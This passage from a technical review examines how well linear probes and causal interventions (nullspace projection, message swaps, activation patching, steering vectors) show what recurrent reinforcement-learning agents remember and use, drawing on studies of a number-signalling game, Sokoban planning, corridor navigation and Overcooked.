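Wu and Xiao attribute the late rise to indirect inference over several steps. A partner that received a wrong symbol may behave differently afterwards, and the agent could infer the error from the partner's later messages. If so, a probe can decode the same label with the same accuracy from two kinds of agent that got the information from different sources, and we can't tell from the probe's score which source an agent used.

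However, the timing rules out this explanation for the previous message. A symbol the agent sends at step 8 reaches its partner at step 9, and the partner's reply would arrive at step 10, after the episode has ended. Without an echo, the hidden state at step 9 can't depend on whether the channel replaced the symbol from step 8. If replacements are random and independent from step to step, no probe could beat the majority baseline.

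A score of 0.96 would therefore require about 96% of the labels at that step to be the same, unless the experiment differed from its description. Another sign of a problem with the data or the labels is that a differently trained probe for the same label averaged only 0.699 over the steps in agents without the echo, which leaves little room for a late rise. Counting the labels at each step would be the obvious first check.

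### Removing one variable to test for another

A researcher who suspects that a probe for one variable is really reading another can try to delete the other variable from the hidden state and fit the probe again. Nullspace projection does this with a linear probe. If the probe's weight vector is w, the projection removes the part of each hidden state that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

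The old probe now gives the same answer for every hidden state. With several labels, the projection removes the directions of all the weight vectors. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes the iterative version, which fits a new probe to what is left, removes its directions too, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds.

Wu and Xiao used this method to test whether the hidden state encodes that a replacement happened, separately from the transmitted symbol. They removed the symbol probe's directions and fitted new probes for the replacement and the symbol. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each true label, so rare symbols count as much as common ones.

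| Step | Symbol, before projection | Symbol, after projection | Replacement, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.623 | 0.432 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.406 | 0.765 |
| 4 | 0.606 | 0.345 | 0.693 |
| Chance | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.500 |

Replacements and the symbol were both still decodable, so the method had not separated them. The iterative version removed about 118 to 120 of the 128 dimensions, but new symbol probes still scored between 0.184 and 0.234, and accuracy for replacements dropped to about 0.53. Wu and Xiao therefore do not claim that the two are independent.

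One reason for the failure is that a network can store the same fact in many places. A probe may use mostly one copy, and the others survive the projection. The projection may also remove the wrong direction. In the example with two units, the probe reads their sum, so the projection removes the sum and leaves the difference. That difference still depends on the variable we wanted to delete, and the correlated variable is no longer available on its own. Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections can't undo this kind of mixing and that enough of them can erase everything. In their experiments on text classifiers, the method removed more of the useful features as the correlation became stronger, until the classifier did no better than chance.

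When two variables' directions overlap, removing one damages the other even if the probe finds exactly the right direction. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) notes that if the directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, projecting out one variable leaves only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. With ρ = 0.9, the other variable shrinks to 44% of its original length. A slanted projection can delete one variable and preserve the other exactly, but it has to stretch some hidden states by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9. The stretching also amplifies any disturbance in those directions.

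The number game has a more basic obstacle. If an agent's symbol depends only on its number and the step, it uses at most three of the seven symbols at any one step. The other four can come back as an echo only after a replacement. Knowing the transmitted symbol is therefore often enough to know that a replacement took place, so a perfect deletion of the symbol would also delete part of the evidence for the replacement.

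### Moving a probe to another network

Trying a probe that works on one network on a second might show whether both store the variable in the same way. The score of Wu and Xiao's own-state probe fell from 1.00 to 0.38 when they moved it between agents trained with and without the echo, and the score of their probe for replacements fell from 0.94 to 0.57.

This is to be expected from networks that trained separately. Renumbering the units of a GRU, or flipping the sign of a unit along with the weights attached to it, would leave the agent's behavior unchanged, but a probe fitted to the original network would fail. Nothing in training makes two networks settle on the same arrangement. Wu and Xiao used the same ten seeds for both kinds of agent, so each agent had a counterpart with the same initial weights, but the two then trained for 60,000 updates on different inputs.

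The drop is therefore weak evidence about the echo. Wu and Xiao point out that the own-state probe, which has nothing to do with the echo, lost even more accuracy than the probe for replacements. A useful baseline would be the drop between two agents that both trained with the echo but from different seeds.

One could also fit a linear map from one network's hidden states to the other's, using the same episodes for both, before applying the probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a map often transferred a concept's direction from one image model to another. For an agent's own number, the map would probably work between almost any two agents that store the number linearly, so success would add little to what separate probes already show.

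### A state or a belief about it

The labels in Wu and Xiao's state probes are the true numbers, not the agent's ideal beliefs about them. The two always match for the agent's own number, but they can differ for the partner's number only if the messages leave some doubt or are misleading.

When the idealised sender from earlier uses the channel that replaces a quarter of messages, the first symbol to arrive stands for a wrong number in 2 out of 28 episodes, or about 7%. If the partner's number is 0 and the symbol for 1 arrives, the state is still 0, but the ideal belief gives 1 a probability of 0.917. If the memory tracks this belief well, the probe will output 1, which counts as an error if the label is the state. A probe that scored better than the ideal belief on many such episodes would be evidence of a leak.

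Testing for a belief requires computing it for each history. Lambrechts and colleagues measured against beliefs instead of true states. In the T-Maze they calculated the beliefs exactly with Bayes' rule. The Mountain Hike has continuous positions, so there they used a particle filter, which approximates the belief with a large set of possible states and updates the set after each observation. Both methods require a complete model of the environment. In the number game this model includes the partner's code, which one could estimate by counting how often the partner sends each symbol for each number at each step. The calculation becomes harder if the partner's symbols also depend on the messages it has received.

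Simply replacing the true numbers with beliefs as training labels changes less than one might think. Among episodes with the same history, the true numbers occur in the proportions given by the belief b_t. The average loss of a probe with outputs q is therefore

−Σ_k b_t(k) log q(k)

whether the label is the true number or the belief itself. With enough episodes from the noisy channel, both kinds of label lead to the same probe. The difference comes in the evaluation, where one compares the probe's probabilities with the ideal belief for each history instead of counting correct answers.

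Some histories are especially informative:

- One symbol for 0, or two in a row. The most likely number is the same, but the belief in it should be stronger after two.
- The symbol for 0 and then the symbol for 1, or the reverse. The belief should be the same in both orders, split almost evenly between the two numbers.
- The symbols for 0, 1 and 2, or three symbols that stand for no number. The belief should be one third for each number in both cases.

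The last pair of histories could show whether a memory holds a belief or a record of the evidence. A probe could decode the correct belief even from a memory that only counts symbols. But a second probe could tell the two histories apart in that memory, and not in one that held only the belief. An agent might also store both the belief and the record.

Wu and Xiao's partner probe can't distinguish a state from a belief, because the messages in that test were almost certainly free of errors and gave the agents little reason for doubt. But the agents had trained with a quarter of messages replaced, so they should have learned that a single symbol isn't conclusive. Recording hidden states on the noisy channel and sorting the episodes by what the agent received would show whether the memory encodes that uncertainty.

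## Does the policy use what the probe finds?

In the three contexts that Wu and Xiao kept out of training, a probe decodes the partner's number perfectly by step 2. Yet the agents' actions about their partners are no more accurate with messages (32.9%) than without them (33.3%). Even their actions about their own numbers, which they saw directly, are right only 33.5% of the time.

Wu and Xiao trace the failure to the way the context enters the network. Each context has its own input, which is 1 when that context applies and 0 otherwise. The inputs for the three new contexts were always 0 during training, so training never adjusted the weights attached to them, and the agents couldn't learn that context 7 means adding 7. The probe can still succeed because the partner's number, unlike the correct action, doesn't depend on the context.

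The failure is therefore not evidence about the contexts used in training. In those contexts, the agents' actions about their partners are nearly as accurate as they can be, and their accuracy falls to chance when silence replaces the messages. The output heads take only h_t as input, so the agents must be using some information in h_t about the partner's number.

The agents may even be using their partner's number in the new contexts. Suppose an agent responds to context 7 as if it were context 2. Its actions about its partner would depend completely on the partner's number, but they would all be off by one and therefore wrong. Another agent might respond to context 7 as if it were context 4 and always be right, because 7 and 4 leave the same remainder after division by 3. Averaged over many agents, such substitutions would give an accuracy of about one third, the same as guessing. The mutual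 information between the action and the partner's number, measured for each agent, context and step, would distinguish the two. It would be 1.58 bits with a consistent substitution and zero with guessing.

The data don't fit an agent that makes the same substitution for both of its actions. Those actions would be right or wrong together, and both would be right about a third of the time. Wu and Xiao found that both were right 12.9% of the time, close to the 11.1% expected from two independent guesses. The two output heads could still be making different substitutions.

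The probe and the policy may also use different parts of h_t. Researchers can test this by changing an input, removing a direction from h_t, or writing a new value into it. The tests later in this list are harder but can provide stronger evidence.

### Changing a message

To test the effect of a message in the number game, one replaces a symbol on its way to the receiver, plays out the rest of the episode, and measures how often the receiver's later actions are right. A symbol that the same sender sent at the same step of another episode is a better-matched replacement than silence, which also changes how often the receiver gets a symbol. Swapping in such a symbol preserves how often each symbol occurs and breaks only its link to the current number.

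After a forced error at step 2, the extra gain from the sender's next message was about the same whether Wu and Xiao compared the message with silence (0.075) or with a symbol from another episode (0.079). The gain was positive in all ten pairs under both comparisons. The choice of comparison mattered more in the game where a number can change. There, the message about the new number improved the receiver's accuracy by 0.387 compared with silence, but by 0.251 compared with a symbol from another episode.

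Silence can also have an effect of its own. When Wu and Xiao forced a wrong symbol onto the channel and replaced the sender's echo with silence, senders in eight of the ten pairs stopped responding to the error. In the other two pairs, the senders still spoke at the next step in 33% and 11% of cases. Wu and Xiao suggest that these senders inferred the error from their partners' reactions, but no reaction could have reached them by then. The senders may have been responding to the silence, which differs from the symbol they intended to send.

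In many tasks, changing an action also changes what every agent observes afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an experiment that reads only the next action can miss the effect on the whole system, so it regenerates the later play after each intervention. In the number game, actions don't affect the environment, but a receiver that gets a different symbol may send different symbols in reply.

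A message test can show that the receiver uses the content of its partner's messages, but not which part of the memory the policy gets that content from. A new symbol may change many parts of the hidden state at once, and the part that the probe reads could change without affecting the action.

### Removing a direction

A more direct test is to project the probe's direction out of the hidden state while the network runs, and measure how much its accuracy on the task drops. Researchers often take a large drop to mean that the network needs the decoded variable, and a drop near zero to mean that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the variable is still in the hidden state after the projection.

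In the same four-layer networks used for the shuffled-label test, Jiang removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. In a transformer on the bracket-nesting task, both probes scored 1.000. In a Mamba network on the odd-or-even task, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in all but two of 60 trained networks.

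Jiang explains this with a two-unit hidden state h = (y, y), where both units hold the same binary variable y. If the probe reads the first unit, the projection leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second unit. If the rest of the network reads the first unit, its performance collapses even though y is still available. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change, even though the network depends on y.

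Testing whether the policy needs the information a probe finds requires removing every linear copy of it. Jiang did this with iterative nullspace projection, removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions at one layer. Removing that many dimensions can damage a network regardless of what they encode, so Jiang also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that the GRUs lost.

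| Task | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | 100 probe directions | 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 60% | 0% | 78% | 2% |
| Order of three objects | 25% | 0% | 85% | 3% |
| Nesting depth | 73% | 14% | 90% | 64% |

For the first two tasks, the larger removals show that the networks needed the decoded variable, even though removing a single direction had lowered performance by less than 5% in networks of every kind. The nesting task shows why the random control is necessary. Removing 100 random directions was nearly as harmful as removing 100 of the probe's directions, and the difference is clear only when 32 are removed.

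Even the larger removals were often incomplete. After 100 directions were removed from the GRUs, a new probe still scored 65% on the odd-or-even task, where guessing gives 50%. In one Mamba network, removing 23 directions brought the probe down to chance but did not hurt the network's performance. That network may still have encoded the variable in a nonlinear form.

Jiang's argument about necessity is convincing, but removing a single direction can still provide evidence that the network uses it. Across 32 combinations of task and network, removing random directions with about as much variance as the probe's direction lowered above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%. If removing the probe's direction lowers it much more than that, the network must be using something along that direction. A drop near zero is much less informative, since the network may be using another copy of the same information.

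A small effect from removing the probe's direction may also mean that the direction carries very little of the hidden state's variation. Researchers often rescale each unit to the same variance before they fit a probe, then convert the weights back. This gives large weights to units that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing that direction lowered performance by 0.02%, while iterative projection lowered it by 89%.

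The layer where a probe reads a variable best may differ from the layer where removing that variable does the most damage. In two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the nesting task, the probe scored highest in the last layer, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. For Mamba, removing it lowered performance by 46 percentage points at the earlier layer and by less than one at the last.

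The number game would need a slightly different experiment from Jiang's, which removed directions from the output of each layer and left intact the memory that a GRU carries from step to step. In Wu and Xiao's agents, h_t is both the output and the memory, so a projection would affect later steps too. After a single projection, the network could restore the number from another copy, while projecting at every step would also remove the restored version. Wu and Xiao applied projections only to recorded hidden states and then fitted new probes, so their results don't show how the agents would have acted.

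### Writing a new value

An agent that has lost a fact can only guess, but so can an agent whose memory is damaged in some other way, so guessing doesn't show which happened. Writing a different fact into the memory avoids this ambiguity because we can predict a particular action. If we change the partner's number in an agent's memory from 0 to 2, the correct action about the partner, according to that memory, changes from (0 + context + t) mod 3 to (2 + context + t) mod 3. Damage alone would produce the predicted action only about a third of the time.

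*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares the two approaches in language models. It measures how completely an intervention changes its target and how well it preserves everything else. All the methods it examines trade one against the other, but those that write a new value tend to be more complete and more reliable than those that remove a concept.

One way to write a value is to copy it from another episode. Take a donor episode with the same own number, context and step but a different partner number, and replace only the part of h_t that the probe reads:

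h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here P projects onto the space spanned by the differences between the probe's weight vectors, which has two dimensions for three labels. The natural controls are:

- a donor with the same partner number, which should leave the action unchanged;
- a random two-dimensional space in place of the probe's, with a change of the same size;
- the remaining 126 dimensions, to show whether the policy reads another copy there.

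Replacing the whole hidden state should always work, since the agent has no other memory. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes such an experiment. Its recurrent agents usually needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only about 50 when they started with the hidden state from a solved episode. Randomising only the dimensions most correlated with the learned behaviour brought the number back to about 250, so those dimensions evidently carried the useful part of the memory.

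Writing a new partner's number into h_t may also have little effect at step t and change the action only at step t + 1, after the next update. This would happen if the GRU keeps the number in one form and computes the answer in another. It may do so because the correct action in the number game depends on the context and the step as well as the partner's number. An output head that always favoured the same action for the same number would be wrong in most contexts, so it has to read features that already combine all three, whereas the probe reads the number in a form that is the same in every context.

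The architecture also limits the immediate effect. Adding the same amount to every score in an output head changes nothing, so a head with three scores responds to only two independent directions in h_t, and a head with seven responds to six. Together, the two action heads and the message head respond to at most 10 of the 128 dimensions at any one step. A change in the other 118 can affect the outputs only through the next update of h_t.

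Adding the probe's weight vector to the hidden state can also change more than the label. Suppose one unit holds the label plus some disturbance and a second unit holds only the disturbance, so that h = (y + n, n). The best linear probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But a real change in the label moves the hidden state along (1, 0), whereas adding the probe's weights also lowers the second unit, as if the disturbance had fallen. A policy that relies on the sum of the two units would not respond, because the two changes cancel. It is safer to add the difference between the average hidden states for the two labels, or to swap in values from a donor.

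When changing an agent's memory doesn't change its behaviour, it is hard to know whether the policy ignores the information or the method didn't work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked its method on a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, using a probe that identified which candidate answer the model favoured during its written reasoning. The study first pushed the hidden state towards a different candidate at the point where the model gives its answer, where a working method should have had an effect. None of 400 answers changed, so the study treats its other results from that method as uninterpretable. Replacing the full hidden state with a donor's in the middle of the reasoning did have an effect. The model mentioned the donor's candidate next in 70% of cases, although its final answer almost never changed.

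### Writing plans into a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success with a game-playing agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The whole board is visible, so there are no hidden facts to remember. The agent's recurrent memory has three layers, each laid out like the board with 32 numbers per square, and it updates three times before each move.

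Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would next push a box off the square and in which direction. Both kinds of probe did far better than probes on the raw board, and their predictions for all the squares together looked like plans, with connected routes from boxes to targets.

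To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route. They also added a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent took that route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of about the same length. There were 200 levels of each type, and the figures are averages over five sets of vectors.

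| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the policy uses what the probe finds, because the agent had to complete a different solution and not just do worse. But the random vectors were surprisingly effective. Their success rates for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked often. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route can make it look blocked. This control makes the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer less impressive.

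Success rates also fell when Bush and colleagues multiplied the vectors by too small or too large a factor. They suggest that weak vectors don't change the plan enough, while strong ones push the memory into states the agent never normally reaches. Changing more squares on the long route raised the success rate when the vectors were weak and lowered it when they were strong.

### A partner's goal that did not redirect the agent

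Calvin Cao applied the same approach to two agents in a 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* The agents start at the bottom of a small grid and walk to goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent receives its own goal but not its partner's, which it must infer by watching the partner move. The agents get a penalty if they collide in a corridor entrance.

Cao trained linear probes on one agent's memory to predict which of three corridors the other agent was heading for. The probes were scored by macro F1, which counts both missed cases and wrong predictions for each corridor and averages the results. The score rose from 0.344 at step 0, about chance, to 0.903 by step 5. Cao then scaled the probe's vector for a corridor to the size of the agent's memory state and added it to that state during a live episode. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly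 at that step, but its later behaviour didn't change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

Cao thinks the probe's direction differs from the directions the policy uses. The memory's 2,016 numbers pass through nonlinear gates and then a linear layer with 256 outputs. The policy may also spread the partner's goal over many weakly correlated dimensions. Cao adds that a distant goal is further removed from the agent's next action than the individual moves and pushes in Sokoban are.

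This explanation is plausible, and the earlier example with a disturbance shows how a perfect probe can point in the wrong direction for writing. But the experiment doesn't test it, and there are at least three other explanations:

- The agent may have had no reason to change its route. Its own goal determines which corridor it needs, so the partner's goal should mainly affect when it enters. An agent that fully believed the false goal might still walk to the same place.
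- The false goal may not have lasted. The agent could still see its partner walking towards the real goal and may have corrected its memory. Bush and colleagues repeated their intervention at every step.
- The vector may have been too large. It was as long as the entire memory state, and Bush and colleagues found that strong interventions can fail.

Replacing the agent's whole memory with one from a donor episode would help separate these possibilities. If that also left its behaviour unchanged, the problem would lie in the task or in the agent's chance to correct its memory, not in the probe's direction.

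The F1 score needs another control, a probe on the current observation. The partner's position is visible, and by step 5 it may already show which corridor the partner is heading for, so this probe might do as well as one on the memory. Bush and colleagues made this comparison for Sokoban, but Cao does not report one.

Cao also worries that because the two agents share weights, the partner's goal might be decodable without real inference from observation. Shared weights can't reveal a goal that changes from episode to episode, and the chance-level score at step 0 suggests that nothing else revealed it at the start either. But sharing weights could still make the goal easier to decode, for instance if the network represents another agent's approach to a corridor with the same features as its own. Training the agents with separate weights, as Cao plans to do, would settle this.

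Cao then tried the method in Overcooked, using existing agents with a GRU. Their encoder compresses the 5-by-5 kitchen into 64 numbers before the recurrent layer, so no part of the memory corresponds to a particular square. Adding the probe's vector for a dish lowered the team's score by 20 points. Cao could not tell what the agent had come to represent, and attributes this to the lack of a spatial layout.

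The drop is weak evidence that the policy used the information about dishes. Almost any serious disturbance could lower the score, and Cao does not report a random-vector control for this experiment. The intervention also didn't imply a particular behaviour to test for, which is a more basic problem than the lack of a spatial layout. In the number game, each false number implies a specific action, so even a GRU with no spatial layout could pass a test for the predicted action.

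### Does behaviour depend on memory at all?

If an agent can play well from its current observation, its memory may contain decodable information that hardly affects its reward. Tessera and colleagues looked for this in 37 cooperative scenarios by measuring how well an agent's history predicts its actions. Their measure, history-action relevance, is the mutual information between the hidden state h_t and the action A_t once the current observation O_t is known:

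HAR = I(h_t; A_t | O_t)

For policies without memory, a window of recent observations replaces h_t. Dividing by H(A_t | O_t), the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observation is known, gives a value between 0 and 1. In the number game, this value would be close to 1 for self-actions after step 0.

Tessera and colleagues compared each value with a baseline made by shuffling the order of each agent's actions within an episode. History-action relevance exceeded this baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory reliably improved returns in only 16 (43%).

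A second measure, private information flow, is meant to show whether one agent's private information helps predict another's actions. With η_t for an agent's history, as before, the flow from agent i to agent j is

PIF = I(η_t^i; A_t^j | η_t^j)

It exceeded its baseline in 26 scenarios, or 70%.

| Benchmark | Scenarios where memory improved returns | Scenarios with private information flow |
|---|---|---|
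| MPE (moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX (combat) | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| MaBrax (simulated robots) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, first version | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The second version of Overcooked hides information from teammates by design, and the measure reflects this. But as defined, the measure's true value should be zero for agents that choose their actions separately. Such agents can act only on their own histories, so once we know everything agent j has observed and done, agent i's history adds no information about j's action. Positive estimates must come from an incomplete record of j's history or from estimation errors. The baseline doesn't remove these errors, because shuffling j's actions also breaks their link to j's own history.

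A better measure for the number game would be the mutual information between the partner's number and the receiver's action, conditioned on the receiver's own number, the context and the step, but not on the messages. After step 0 the receivers are right 97.5% of the time, so by Fano's bound this mutual information is at least 1.39 bits. The same measure would show whether the partner's number still affects actions in the new contexts.

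Tessera and colleagues stress that their measures describe statistical dependence, not causes. The measures also depend on the training method, so a better algorithm might produce agents that use memory where these didn't. Memory gave no significant advantage even in Hanabi, a standard test of acting on hidden information.

Their results for Overcooked suggest a better setting for the kind of test that Cao attempted. Memory didn't reliably improve returns in any of the 16 Overcooked scenarios, so changing an agent's memory of its partner there might have little effect even with a perfect method. Mon-Williams and colleagues built a version where agents can assign subtasks to their partners. In that version, agents with memory that had trained with many partners did better than agents without memory, and more often gave partners the subtask they were faster at. Writing "faster at serving" into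 such an agent's memory should make it assign the partner to serving, while writing in a random vector of the same length should not.
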